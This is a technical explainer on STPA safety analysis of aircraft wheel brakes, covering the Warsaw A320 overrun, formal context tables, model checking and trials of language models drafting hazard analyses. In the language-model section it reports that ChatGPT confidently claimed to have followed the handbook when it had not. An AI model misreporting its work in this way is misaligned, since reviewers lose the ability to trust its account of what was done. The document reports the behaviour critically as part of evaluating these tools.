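The wet-runway overrun that Leveson and Thomas describe, the crash of a Lufthansa Airbus A320 in Warsaw in September 1993, shows how much such values can matter. According to Thomas (2018), the software delayed the wheel brakes by 4 seconds and the thrust reversers by 9. By the time the reversers could deploy, the aircraft was 1,525 metres down a 2,800-metre runway. Two people died and 51 were seriously injured. The software had required a load of 6.3 tons before it treated the wheels as on the ground, and Airbus later lowered the threshold to 2 tons. A lower threshold helps the software detect a light touchdown sooner but also makes a false detection more likely. Engineers therefore have to check the value they choose for C-3 against the constraints that forbid slowing the aircraft at the wrong time.

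Inverting a UCA can also produce a constraint that is too strict. SC-6.2 allows uneven deceleration as long as the crew keeps directional control and the aircraft stays on the runway, but C-6 prohibits all uneven braking during the landing roll. Anti-skid systems often release the brake on a skidding wheel while the others keep braking. A BSCU that followed C-6 strictly might be unable to do this, although anti-skid is one of its responsibilities. The engineers would have to reword C-6, for example by limiting how uneven the braking may be and for how long.

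For human controllers, Thomas turns the constraints into operating procedures. The crew's procedure would be to power off the BSCU when the wheel brakes behave abnormally. It would also have to explain what counts as abnormal, and the cockpit would have to give the pilots a way to notice abnormal behavior.

### Are the four types complete?

Leveson and Thomas write that the four types are "provably complete", meaning that no other category of unsafe control action exists. They do not give the proof alongside this claim, but Thomas's 2024 slides contain the main idea. He draws a safe command on a timeline and places the unsafe variants around it. The argument by cases goes roughly like this:

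1. The controller does not give the command. If this leads to a hazard, the type is "not provided".
2. The controller gives the command in a situation where no version of it would be safe. The type is "provided".
3. Some version would be safe, but the controller gives too much, too little, the wrong direction or too many repetitions. The type is again "provided".
4. The content is right, but the command starts outside the safe period or comes in the wrong order. The type is "too early, too late or out of order".
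5. The content and the start are right, but the command ends outside the safe period. The type is "stopped too soon or applied too long".
6. The content, order, start and end are all within safe limits. The command is then safe, so there is no UCA.

The completeness argument is valid, but it proves less than "provably complete" suggests. A controller either gives a command or doesn't, so "provided" and "not provided" already cover every possibility. *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) accordingly treats these two as the basic types and the others as more specific statements about timing. Other divisions would be just as complete. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* uses "not provided when needed", "wrongly provided when not needed", "incorrect magnitude" and "incorrect timing".

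The extra types are useful mainly as reminders. STPA's developers added "applied too long" in 2011, after a more systematic search found unsafe commands that analysts had missed. Those commands already belonged logically under "provided", but nothing had prompted analysts to look for them.

Analysts can also miss UCAs even when the set of types is complete, because they examine only the commands in the control structure. If they leave a command out of the structure, they won't consider any of the ways it could be unsafe.

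Analysts can also miss a context. The table for the Brake command has an entry for every type but omits a rejected takeoff, when the autobrake is also supposed to brake. Leveson and Thomas label the table a partial example and include a larger set in an appendix, so the omission is not an oversight. But a team that stopped once every type had an entry would have missed one of the most important situations for the brakes. Software can list combinations of conditions, but an analyst still has to choose which conditions to combine.

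Unsafe combinations of commands are harder to find when analysts examine one command at a time. An autobrake command and a pilot's manual braking might each be safe alone but unsafe together. Analysts can describe such a combination within the four types by putting the other controller's action in the context, but the table doesn't prompt them to. *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (Kopeikin, 2024) extended STPA to search for unsafe combinations across several controllers. In a case study of crewed and uncrewed aircraft working together, the extended method found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed.

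A missing hazard can also hide a UCA. Suppose the autobrake brakes so hard on landing that it throws a passenger against the seat in front. The injury counts as loss L-1, but none of the four aircraft hazards covers it, because the aircraft may stay intact, on the runway and clear of other objects. An analyst who considers excessive braking may notice the problem and add a hazard, but one who checks only for the listed hazards will mark the command as safe.

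The formal version by Asare and colleagues has the same limits. An engineer supplies the variables that describe the system, the timing of the commands and the safety constraints, and the method determines which commands are hazardous. For the power source, the variables are whether the door is open and whether the power is on, and the constraint is that the power must be off unless the door is completely closed. If the enclosure were large enough for a person to step inside, someone could close the door behind them and turn on the power. The analysis would miss this hazard because it has no variable for a person inside.

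## What could cause an unsafe control action, or defeat a safe one?

Constraint C-1 requires the autobrake to brake during the landing roll when the BSCU is armed. In step four, the analysts look for ways the system could still violate that constraint and write each one as a loss scenario.

Analysts need to search separately for the causes of unsafe commands and for the reasons safe commands fail. If the BSCU never commands braking, the cause is in the BSCU or in the information it receives. If it commands braking and the aircraft still doesn't slow, the cause is downstream, in the valves, the brakes or the runway surface. For both searches, analysts need the sensors and actuators they left out of the control structure earlier.

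### Why a controller acts unsafely

Leveson and Thomas give four general reasons why a controller might give or withhold a command unsafely:

- **It fails physically.** The BSCU loses power during the landing roll, for example.
- **Its control algorithm is flawed.** The programmers may have implemented it wrongly, the specification may have been wrong, or the system may have changed since. For people, the algorithm includes procedures and training. A crew might see a BSCU fault message and leave the unit on because no procedure tells them to switch it off.
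- **Another controller sends it an unsafe command.** The crew might power off the BSCU just when the aircraft needs anti-skid. Analysts should already have found this in step three, when they examined the crew's commands.
- **Its process model is wrong.** The BSCU's variables show the aircraft in the air when it is on the runway.

One common flaw is designing an algorithm on the assumption that earlier commands worked. The BSCU might withhold the Brake command because it has already sent one and has no feedback showing that the earlier command had no effect.

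A process model can be wrong because feedback is incorrect, late, missing or not provided for in the design, or because the controller misreads or ignores correct feedback. A controller may ignore feedback when it is switched off or busy, or when it has no variable to update. If a signal is missing, the controller may use a default value that is false. Process models also include assumptions about how the process responds. Leveson and Thomas count the tuning constants of an ordinary feedback regulator among these assumptions, since badly chosen constants can make the system unstable.

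*Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* takes a narrower view and traces each UCA to a false belief that the command is safe. An analyst who followed that literally would miss power losses and programming errors.

### Working through UCA-1

The analysts work backwards from UCA-1, in which the autobrake does not brake during the landing roll:

1. They ask what process model would make the BSCU withhold the command. One answer is that the aircraft is still in the air.
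2. They ask what feedback would leave the BSCU with that model. It might receive no touchdown indication.
3. They ask why the indication could be missing when the aircraft really is on the runway. On a flooded runway the tyres may hydroplane, or ride up on a layer of water, so the wheels turn too slowly to show a landing.

The handbook first shows this scenario without the cause of the missing feedback and marks it as unfinished, because engineers can't prevent missing feedback without knowing why it is missing. In the complete scenario, the aircraft lands with the BSCU armed and the wheels hydroplane. The BSCU receives no touchdown indication, continues to treat the aircraft as airborne, and does not brake. The aircraft then slows too little, which is hazard H-4.1. Leveson and Thomas also list other reasons for the missing indication, including filtering that delays the wheel-speed signal,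 a crosswind landing that gives conflicting signals, and failed sensors or switches.

Another answer at step 1 is that the BSCU wrongly treats the aircraft as stopped. During anti-skid operation, the measured wheel speed can briefly drop to zero while the aircraft is still moving fast. The reading is correct for the wheel, but the BSCU takes it to mean that the aircraft has stopped and withholds the Brake command. Two BSCU functions, anti-skid and autobrake, interfere with each other although no part has failed. How much braking the aircraft loses depends on the software. If the BSCU stored "stopped" and never checked again, a momentary zero could end automatic braking for the rest of the landing, much as the Mars Polar Lander's flag kept a momentary signal.

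### When the command is right

The aircraft can also fail to slow even when the BSCU sends the Brake command on time. A wiring error may stop the command from reaching the brakes, or an actuator may fail or respond too slowly. An attacker who blocked the command would have the same effect.

Even if the command gets through, the controlled process may not respond as intended. In the handbook's examples, an earlier command has put the brakes into an alternate mode that bypasses the BSCU, or a leak has left too little hydraulic pressure. The brakes may also grip the wheels while the tyres slide over water on the runway. Hydroplaning can therefore both keep the BSCU from detecting the landing and make the brakes ineffective, and better touchdown detection would solve only the first problem.

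Equipment can also act without a command. If a hydraulic valve fails during takeoff, the brakes may come on even though the BSCU has sent no command. The BSCU still satisfies C-2, which prohibits it from braking during a normal takeoff, but the aircraft may not accelerate enough. Preventing this requires a constraint on the hydraulics as well as on the BSCU.

### Lufthansa flight 2904

The overrun at Warsaw on 14 September 1993 combined several of these causes. The official *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) includes a second-by-second timeline. Other crews had reported windshear, a sudden change in wind, so the pilots approached about 20 knots faster than normal. The tailwind at touchdown was 18 knots, above the aircraft's limit of 10. The pilot banked against the crosswind, and the right main wheels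 touched down 770 metres along the runway, nine seconds before the left ones.

The pilot tried the wheel brakes right after the first contact, found that they didn't work and asked the other pilot to help. Each braking system had its own conditions:

| System | Condition for use |
|---|---|
| Ground spoilers, wing panels that reduce lift | Both main shock absorbers compressed, or wheel speed above 72 knots on both sides |
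| Thrust reversers | Both main shock absorbers compressed |
| Wheel brakes, normal mode | Wheel speed on both sides above 80% of a reference speed that the computer calculates |

The spoilers and reversers unlocked when the left wheels touched, and the wheel brakes began to work about four seconds later, about 13 seconds after the first contact. Thomas's four-second delay covers only the time after the left wheels touched. (The Warsaw commission is inconsistent about the brakes. It gives the 80% rule in its system description but attributes the delay to the 72-knot condition in its narrative.) The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres beyond the end.

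The crew had chosen to land without the autobrake, so this was not exactly UCA-1. An analyst studying the crew's commands would record that the pilots gave a safe command that had no effect, while one studying the BSCU would record a UCA, because the BSCU did not brake when the crew requested it. Both would have to explain the same low wheel speed, so a team has two chances to find the problem.

The accident also has examples of all four reasons for a wrong process model:

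| Reason | At Warsaw |
|---|---|
| Wrong feedback | The tower gave the crew a wind report that did not match the tailwind, and its weather data arrived late |
| Correct feedback misread or ignored | The cockpit display showed the tailwind, but the crew did not react to it; the contact on the right side made them think both sides were down |
| Feedback late or missing | The left shock absorber did not register the landing for nine seconds |
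| Necessary information not provided | Lufthansa's manual allowed 20 extra knots in windshear but gave no method for calculating the longer landing distance |

### Why a list of causes is not a scenario

Leveson and Thomas warn against listing factors such as "wheel speed sensor failure" and "loss of power" in isolation, because analysts who consider one factor at a time, as in an FMEA, can miss how several factors interact.

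Warsaw supports this advice. Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, modelled the landing using the official data and some estimates of his own. He calculated that when the nose wheel came down, at 149 knots, the wings still carried 49.5 tonnes of the aircraft's weight and the wheels only 9.3. The two main shock absorbers needed 6.3 tonnes each, or 12.6 in total, to compress. The light load, worn tyres and standing water also made the tyres hydroplane, so the wheels did not spin up. The extra speed helped to defeat both signs of a landing, shock absorber compression and wheel speed. An analyst who listed "shock absorber not compressed" and "wheels not spinning" separately might have assumed they were independent and wrongly counted each as a backup for the other.

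The handbook's example only partly follows the advice. It lists hydroplaning and a crosswind landing as alternative reasons for the missing touchdown indication, each sufficient on its own. At Warsaw they happened together, and excess speed, which the example does not list, made both more harmful.

In Leyman's model, the aircraft needed 3,160 metres to stop, on a runway of 2,800. He then changed one factor at a time:

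| Single change | Distance to stop |
|---|---|
| Normal wet-runway friction, with the same delay | 2,910 m |
| No delay to the brakes and spoilers | 2,745 m |
| Airspeed no more than 20 knots above the reference speed | 2,700 m |

Removing the delay or reducing the airspeed would have kept the aircraft on the runway, but by 100 metres at most, a small margin for a model that relies on estimates. In his text, Leyman attributes a distance of 2,510 metres to different braking logic, but in his table that figure also assumes normal friction.

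Leyman concluded that it isn't useful to single out one cause. The Warsaw commission named the crew's decisions as the cause and added that the aircraft's design and gaps in the manual had affected what the crew did. The whole scenario is more useful to a designer than either conclusion because it shows several places where a change could have prevented the accident.

### From scenarios to requirements

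MIT STAMP Workshop's *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (2025) describes a standard that covers both finding scenarios and writing requirements to prevent or manage them. For the wheel brakes, engineers could derive requirements like these:

| Scenario | Possible requirement |
|---|---|
| The BSCU loses power during the landing roll | Manual braking must work without the BSCU, and the crew must receive a warning within a set time |
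| A processing delay makes the Brake command late | The BSCU must meet the time limit in C-3 even when its processor is at maximum load |
| Hydroplaning hides the landing | The BSCU must detect touchdown within a set time on a flooded runway, including when only one side is down |
| Anti-skid operation makes the wheel speed read zero | The BSCU must not infer a stop from wheel speed alone, and must check it against the inertial reference unit |
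| A wiring error loses the Brake command | The BSCU must compare brake pressure with its command and warn the crew if they disagree |
| The brakes are in alternate mode | The BSCU and the crew must both receive feedback showing which mode is active |
| A leak leaves too little hydraulic pressure | A separate supply must hold enough pressure for one full stop |
| The brakes work but the tyres hydroplane | The aircraft must have another way to slow down, and the crew must have landing distances for flooded runways |
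| A valve failure applies the brakes during takeoff | No single valve failure may apply the brakes |

These requirements are more specific than C-1. Some apply to the manual or the hydraulics, which an engineer looking only at the BSCU's code would not change.

The touchdown requirement is the hardest to meet, because faster detection also makes false detection in the air more likely. Leyman notes that the Airbus A330 and A340 needed only one main landing gear and the nose gear on the ground. He also understood from informal contacts that Airbus had introduced logic to reduce lift slightly at touchdown. This puts more weight on the wheels, so the existing sensors can detect the landing sooner. The Warsaw commission recommended that Airbus study a way for crews to use the spoilers and reversers in an emergency when the automatic conditions were not met. The pilots in Warsaw had no such override,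 but a pilot who wrongly believed the aircraft was on the ground could also have used one.

### Thomas's formal procedure

The handbook gives many possible causes but only a loose method for finding them. Step three gives analysts a fixed sentence form for UCAs, and practitioners who found step four "ad-hoc" asked for something similar there. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) sets out a procedure to meet that request. The procedure is intended to help beginners who get stuck, reduce repetition, give reviewers a way to find gaps, and make large systems manageable.

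The analysts start with four broad scenarios for each UCA, one for each part of the control loop. For UCA-1 they are:

| Class | Broad scenario | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe controller behaviour | Feedback correctly indicates the landing roll, but the BSCU does not command braking | The weight switches show a landing, but the BSCU treats a brief zero wheel speed as a stop |
| 2. Unsafe feedback | The aircraft is in the landing roll, but feedback does not adequately indicate it | The wheels hydroplane and turn too slowly |
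| 3. Unsafe control path | The BSCU commands braking, but the brakes do not receive the command | A wiring error loses the command |
| 4. Unsafe process behaviour | The brakes receive the command, but the aircraft does not slow as it should | Hydraulic pressure is too low |

For classes 3 and 4, analysts reverse the UCA by assuming that the controller acted correctly, then look for ways the result could still be unsafe. For UCA-2, where the danger is braking during takeoff, class 3 becomes "the BSCU does not command braking, but the brakes receive a command". Thomas gives a version of each class for all four types of UCA, so analysts can write the broad scenarios almost mechanically.

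The four classes together cover the control loop. When a UCA happens, the feedback either indicated the true context (class 1) or did not (class 2). When the controller acts correctly and the outcome is still unsafe, the command either changed on its way to the process (class 3) or did not (class 4). Only the broad classes are complete in this way. Thomas's lists of specific causes within them end in "etc.", and analysts still need engineering knowledge to fill them in.

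They then go through four sub-steps:

1. Write the broad scenarios.
2. Look for solutions, such as new feedback or a different division of responsibilities.
3. Refine the scenarios with more detail about the design.
4. Look for solutions to the refined scenarios.

*STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024), a shorter version of the tutorial, calls for refinement only where the team has not already found a solution. A broad solution may remove the need to study dozens of detailed causes.

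To refine a scenario, the team can ask engineers who know the system what could cause it, both with and without a failure. On one project, this took less than 15 minutes for a class 1 scenario. For a more thorough search, Thomas divides the controller into its responsibilities, control algorithm, process model, rules for interpreting feedback, internal modes and other inputs, and asks how each could explain the UCA. He also applies the four types of UCA to process model updates, which may be missing, wrong, early or late, or may stop too soon or continue too long.

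He demonstrates the procedure on the Mars Polar Lander. For class 2, he assumes that the touchdown sensor works correctly but indicates a landing while the lander is still in the air. The leg must then have moved enough to trigger the sensor, so the team asks the engineers what could move it that much during descent. One answer is the leg unfolding. Possible solutions include ignoring very short signals or checking them against the radar.

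Class 1 leads to a different flaw, the stored signal, because the sensors correctly showed no contact when the software cut the engines. Thomas's solution prohibits engine shutdown without an active landing indication, which would have saved the lander even with the false signals. A team that thought only about bad sensor data might have missed this. Thomas already knew the cause of the accident when he built the example, so it illustrates the procedure but doesn't test it.

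Thomas lists 14 applications since 2016, in fields including nuclear power, spaceflight, aviation, cars and online software, and reports that every one revealed important scenarios that people had overlooked. He says these included catastrophic flaws in certified aircraft control systems, and flaws in online software that were found about a week before they would have caused large outages.

These results are encouraging but hard to judge. Many of the 14 are MIT theses or projects with MIT researchers. The tutorials do not name the systems with the most serious flaws or give the number of new scenarios. They also do not compare the procedure with a second analysis of equal effort by the older method, which matters because a second look at a complex system will often find something new, whatever the method. Thomas acknowledges that the procedure has more rules and takes longer to teach, and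 that it is unclear whether it takes longer to carry out.

Other analysts have begun to use the procedure. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) presents it as four guiding questions. An exercise at the STAMP Workshop (2026) applied the four classes to an engineer operating an online service while part of it still ran a faulty version of the software.

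## How far can the analysis be formalised and automated?

Thomas developed a similar procedure for step three in his doctoral thesis, before his procedure for step four. *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) reduces the types of unsafe control action to two, given and withheld, and treats the context as an assignment of values to variables, such as "the train is moving" and "there is no emergency". Analysts derive the variables from the hazards. For example, if a train's doors must not open while it is moving, the door controller's process model needs a variable for motion.

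When contexts have this form, a program can list them all and pair each one with every command, both given and withheld. It usually can't determine which combinations lead to a hazard, because that would require a complete model of the system and its surroundings, which rarely exists early in a project. Engineers therefore go through the list and remove the harmless entries.

### Predicates and rules

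Thomas records the engineers' answers as two predicates, which are true or false for each combination of a hazard H, a controller SC, a command CA and a context Co:

- HP(H, SC, CA, Co) is true if H results when SC gives CA in Co.
- HNP(H, SC, CA, Co) is true if H results when SC does not give CA in Co.

A third predicate, R(SC, CA, Co), is true if the controller must give the command in that context. Two rules connect it to the hazards, with ⇒ for "implies" and ¬ for "not":

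HP(H, SC, CA, Co) ⇒ ¬R(SC, CA, Co)

HNP(H, SC, CA, Co) ⇒ R(SC, CA, Co)

If giving a command causes a hazard, the requirements must not call for it. If withholding it causes a hazard, they must. When neither does, safety leaves the choice open and the system's purpose decides. When both do, no R can satisfy the two rules. A program can search for such cases with a consistency check, which must hold for every pair of hazards H1 and H2:

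HP(H1, SC, CA, Co) ⇒ ¬HNP(H2, SC, CA, Co)

If the check fails, the design has put the controller in a situation with no safe choice.

### Eight contexts for a train door

Thomas's main example is a controller for train doors. It has three hazards: the doors close on a person, the doors open while the train is moving or outside a station, and people cannot get out in an emergency. An emergency here is anything that requires evacuation. With three variables of two values each, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 contexts. For the command "open the doors", they are:

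| Train | Position | Emergency | Hazard if given? | Hazard if withheld? | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | At platform | No | No | No | None from safety |
| Stopped | At platform | Yes | No | Yes | Must open |
| Stopped | Not at platform | No | Yes | No | Must not open |
| Stopped | Not at platform | Yes | No | Yes | Must open |
| Moving | At platform | No | Yes | No | Must not open |
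| Moving | Not at platform | No | Yes | No | Must not open |
| Moving | At platform | Yes | Yes | Yes | Conflict |
| Moving | Not at platform | Yes | Yes | Yes | Conflict |

The two "must open" rows differ only in the train's position, so a program can merge them into one requirement to open the doors if the train is stopped and there is an emergency. A second requirement, to open the doors when the train stops at a platform, comes from the train's ordinary purpose. Thomas also records whether a command is hazardous when it comes early or late, so the engineers have to set a maximum delay for opening the doors in an emergency.

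In the last two rows, open doors could let people fall from the train, and closed doors could trap them with a fire. Door software can't resolve this conflict, so Thomas looks for changes elsewhere. Passengers could have a way into the next car, and the brakes could stop the train to end the danger quickly. If engineers have ranked the hazards, a program could select the less serious one, but he thinks a design should not normally cause a hazard on purpose.

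Whether the check finds the conflict depends on how the engineers fill in the table. Thomas calls an emergency in a moving train a conflict, but his table for the withheld command marks keeping the doors closed in a moving train as safe in every case, so the check would miss the conflict if it used his entries. It finds the conflict here because the table above lists trapped passengers as a hazard.

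The row for a train stopped between stations in an emergency also depends on judgement. Taken literally, the list of hazards prohibits open doors outside a station, which would make this row a conflict too. Thomas marks opening the doors as safe because passengers need to evacuate. That is sensible, but the engineers should then reword the hazard, because otherwise a colleague who applies it literally will get a different result.

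Comparing requirements with the table can also expose careless wording. In an earlier report with the same title, Thomas (2012) summarises one generated requirement as opening the doors when they are closing on a person and the train is stopped. His table marks opening the doors as hazardous when the train is not at a platform and there is no emergency. The requirement as worded doesn't exclude that case, so a program would reject it.

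The thesis describes a harder conflict at a nuclear power plant. If a tube in the steam generator ruptures, radioactive coolant leaks into the steam system, and closing a valve in the main steam line helps to contain it. But closing the valve also cuts off the normal way of cooling the reactor, which is dangerous if the backup systems are inadequate. Thomas assumes that it may be best to leave the valve open when both problems occur together, and he asks experts to review this assumption. Even if the program applies the rules correctly, the requirements it generates depend on the assumption.

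### Keeping the tables manageable

The number of contexts is the product of the number of values each variable can take. Ten variables with three values each give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 contexts. Each context needs two answers, one for giving the command and one for withholding it. At ten seconds per answer, one command would take about 328 hours.

Thomas suggests several ways to reduce the work:

- Use broad variables. "Emergency" can cover fire, smoke and toxic gas, because the door controller only needs to know that people must get out.
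- Use only the values that matter. A train's speed can become "stopped" or "moving". The values still have to cover every possibility, and "open" and "closed" leave out a half-open door.
- Merge rows that have the same answer. When Thomas adds a fourth variable, for whether someone is in the doorway, the 16 contexts for the withheld command fit into six rows.
- Write rules that fill in many rows. For the nuclear plant, the rule that closing the valve is hazardous whenever the backup systems are inadequate fills 8 of 16 rows. Software can then report rules that contradict each other and rows that no rule covers.
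- Analyse the broad variables first, define how sensor readings determine them, and let a program generate the detailed table.

Merging the rows hid the conflict, because one of the six merged rows covers every moving train, with or without an emergency.

The detailed tables also need care, because their contexts are sensor readings, which may differ from the actual conditions. The table for the train doors has ten sensor inputs, or 1,024 combinations if each has two values. Engineers don't have to read all of them, because a program can condense the table into a few requirements. In some rows, two speed sensors read "stopped" and a third reads "moving", and the table treats the train as moving. It therefore allows the doors to stay closed even when the smoke and gas sensors have both detected danger. If the third speed sensor is faulty, this traps passengers in a stopped train. Engineers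 look for such errors in step four.

### Temporal logic and model checking

Engineers can also translate constraints into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how a system behaves over time. Constraint C-2, which prohibits the BSCU from braking during a normal takeoff, becomes

G(takeoff → ¬brake)

where "takeoff" means a normal takeoff, the arrow means "implies" and G means "at every moment". C-1, which requires braking during the landing roll, needs an operator for "eventually". That alone would be too weak, because software that braked only after the aircraft had left the runway would satisfy it. The time limit in C-3 requires a form of the logic that can measure time.

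A model checker is a program that takes such a formula and a model of the software, written as states and the possible steps between them. If the model is finite, the checker can examine every state the software could reach. It either establishes that the formula always holds or gives a counterexample, a sequence of steps that violates it. For C-2, the counterexample might be a series of wheel speeds and throttle positions that ends with the BSCU braking during takeoff.

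Engineers can also use counterexamples to generate tests. For example, they might ask the checker to prove that the BSCU never brakes after a rejected takeoff. This claim should be false, so the checker should return a series of inputs that makes the BSCU brake, which the engineers can then try on the real computer. Context tables can provide tests too, since each row with a requirement gives the conditions to set up and the command to expect.

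Abdulkhaleq and Wagner presented XSTAMPP, a software platform for this kind of work, in 2015. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a related STPA tool from the University of Stuttgart that was demonstrated in a case study involving BMW. The tool's developers later added a model checker to verify software against the results of an STPA.

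A successful proof covers every sequence of inputs that the model allows, far more than engineers could test, but it depends on the analysts having described the right things. For the Mars Polar Lander, the constraint would be that the software never stops the engines before touchdown. If "touchdown" in the formula meant the software's own flag, the proof would succeed and the lander would still crash. If it meant contact with the ground, the checker would need a model of the legs and their sensors. The checker could have found the fault if that model included the sensors' false signals, but an analyst who didn't know about them would leave them out and again get a successful proof.

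A missing variable causes the same problem. The eight-row table has no variable for a person in the doorway, so it sets no safety requirement when a train is standing at a platform and there is no emergency. Software that met every requirement in the table could keep the doors closed on a passenger. A proof about commands also doesn't cover equipment that acts without a command.

### Language models as analysts

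A short program can list the contexts, but identifying variables, judging hazards and writing scenarios take engineering knowledge. Researchers have tried using large language models for these tasks.

*Using ChatGPT to do STPA* (Thomas, 2024) reports an early trial with poor results. Thomas gave ChatGPT the handbook and asked for the losses and hazards of a telecommunications satellite. The first hazards it produced were component faults, such as a malfunction in the thermal control system. Getting two acceptable hazards took 22 rounds of correction and about two hours. Thomas estimates that a person who has learned the method needs 10 to 20 minutes for the same task, and an expert another 10 to 20 to review the result. He used plain prompts, and models have improved greatly since then. He also saw a problem for reviewers, because the wrong answers would have looked reasonable to people without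 STPA training, and ChatGPT's responses confidently stated that it had followed the handbook when it had not.

Other early results were better but still mixed. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites a study by Charalampidou and colleagues in which about half of the UCAs written by ChatGPT with GPT-4 needed expert correction.

Raeisdanaei and colleagues tested a later model, GPT-4o, on the handbook's wheel brakes. They gave it the losses, the hazards, some examples and a control structure that people had drawn, then asked for 50 UCAs and 50 loss scenarios. Reviewers familiar with STPA rated them as follows:

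| Rating | UCAs | Loss scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and useful | 39 | 49 |
| Correct but useless | 6 | 1 |
| Incorrect | 5 | 0 |

Some of the UCAs are good, such as one in which the autobrake brakes too late after a rejected takeoff, a situation missing from the handbook's short table. But another makes no sense because it links a failure to engage the autobrake to the hazard of two aircraft coming too close in flight.

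The scores for the scenarios are less convincing. The prompt's list of hazards included some that the handbook gives for other systems, such as a satellite and a nuclear plant, and 22 of the 50 scenarios were linked to these. One describes a communication error that stops a satellite from collecting scientific data. The reviewers rated all 22 correct and useful, though these scenarios contribute little to an analysis of wheel brakes. Without them, 27 useful scenarios remain. Some of those only restate a hazard with a broad cause, such as a structural failure of the wing that results in loss of airframe integrity, and a designer could not tell from them what to change.

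The handbook is public, so GPT-4o may have seen the example in training. Raeisdanaei and colleagues also did not compare the model with human analysts, count what it missed or time the review. In their more encouraging test of links between hazards and losses, which covered 75 possible pairs from five systems, the model found every link in the handbook. It also proposed extra links, including at least one that the handbook had wrongly omitted, between a non-patient's exposure to radiation and the loss that covers injury to non-patients.

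Language models do worse without human help. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA on their own and found that both failed to build on their earlier answers. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) reported a similar test of HAZOP, in which only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid.

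Language models seem better suited to narrower tasks. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, 2025) found them effective at working through a checklist of ways a control action could go wrong, though this was a qualitative judgement. Antunes da Silva (2025) built a tool on BERT, an older and smaller kind of language model, to pick out losses, hazards and constraints from documents that describe how a planned system will operate. Its precision and recall were both about 0.89, so roughly one in nine of its selections was wrong and it missed about one in nine of the items it should have found, not counting hazards that nobody had written down.

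### Letting code control the list

Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, combine a language model with the kind of systematic listing that Thomas proposed. The model drafts the losses, hazards and control structure. Ordinary code then creates four entries for every command, one for each UCA type, and the model has to fill each entry with a UCA or explain why none applies. Further checks flag vague constraints and doubtful references to safety standards.

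They tested five models on a car's emergency braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing system. The average number of UCAs per system ranged from 45 with GPT-4o to 183 with Claude Sonnet 4. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so these figures are a poor guide to what newer models can do.

The code guarantees that every command in the control structure has an entry, but the language model generates the list of commands. When Tetteh and colleagues had their tool analyse itself, GPT-4o produced 48 UCAs and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 248. At four entries per command, this implies 12 commands in one structure and 62 in the other, from the same description. Both analyses would pass a check that every command had all four types of UCA. The larger analysis isn't necessarily better, since it may contain more trivial commands, and no safety engineers have independently scored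 the results.

The tool can also make missing work look finished. When one model's answers for eight entries were cut off, the software recorded those entries as "not applicable". The log shows what happened, but a reviewer who saw only the table could think the model had considered the entries and found no UCA.

Tetteh and colleagues wrote 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes, such as invented references or missing UCA types, and scored the answers from 0 to 2. A set of 21 rules specific to safety analysis raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85, while general instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest had almost no effect.

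### How a draft affects the reviewer

Most of these proposals rely on an engineer to correct the model's draft. Siddique argues that reading the draft first can make the engineer's own analysis worse, because the draft suggests what kinds of hazard to look for and checking it takes time away from finding what it left out. An engineer may also doubt a concern that the model did not raise. Siddique estimates that reviewers spend 60% to 70% of their effort on checking, but this is not a measurement. The best evidence he cites is from outside safety engineering, a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI help reduced performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities.

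He suggests that people and the model work separately and then combine their results, or that people finish a first analysis before asking the model for gaps. A calculation shows why the order could matter. Suppose an engineer working alone finds 70% of the hazards, a model finds 50%, and their findings are statistically independent. Together they find 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 85%. If reading the model's draft first reduces the engineer's share to 40%, the combined figure is 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 70%, no better than the engineer alone. The benefit would also shrink if the engineer and the model tended to overlook the same hazards, which is plausible when both have learned from the same handbook and published examples.

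## How would a fault tree or an FMEA treat the same system?

Engineers had already analysed wheel brakes with the older methods when Leveson and Thomas used the brakes to teach STPA. ARP 4761, a guideline for assessing the safety of civil aircraft, contains a wheel brake example. *A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes* (Fleming, Thomas and Leveson, 2015) reanalyses that example with STPA. *Formal Design and Safety Analysis of AIR6110 Wheel Brake System* (Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues) studies a fuller version with eight braked wheels, two hydraulic circuits and a reserve of pressure for emergencies.

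The calculation is easier to do by hand for a much simpler system, in which the BSCU has two channels, either of which can command the brakes, and a single hydraulic supply drives the brakes. This version leaves out the pilots' manual braking for now.

### A fault tree for the brakes

Bell Laboratories developed fault tree analysis in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile. The unwanted event at the root of a tree is called its top event. According to NASA's guide to the method, *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), three trees gave a complete overview of the missile. Their top events were an inadvertent programmed launch, an accidental motor ignition and a faulty launch.

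The guide's main rule for building a tree is to "think small". At each step the analyst writes down only the immediate causes of an event, because jumping ahead to a distant cause can hide others. If the wheels do not brake on landing, either the brakes have no hydraulic pressure or they have no command. They have no command only if both channels fail to send one. An OR gate needs one of its inputs to be true, and an AND gate needs all of them:

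- No braking on landing: OR
  - H: the hydraulic supply fails
  - No Brake command: AND
    - A: channel A sends no command
    - B: channel B sends no command

A cut set is a combination of basic events that causes the top event. It is minimal if every event in it is necessary. This tree has two minimal cut sets, {H} and {A, B}. The combination {H, A} also causes the top event, but it is not minimal because H alone is enough.

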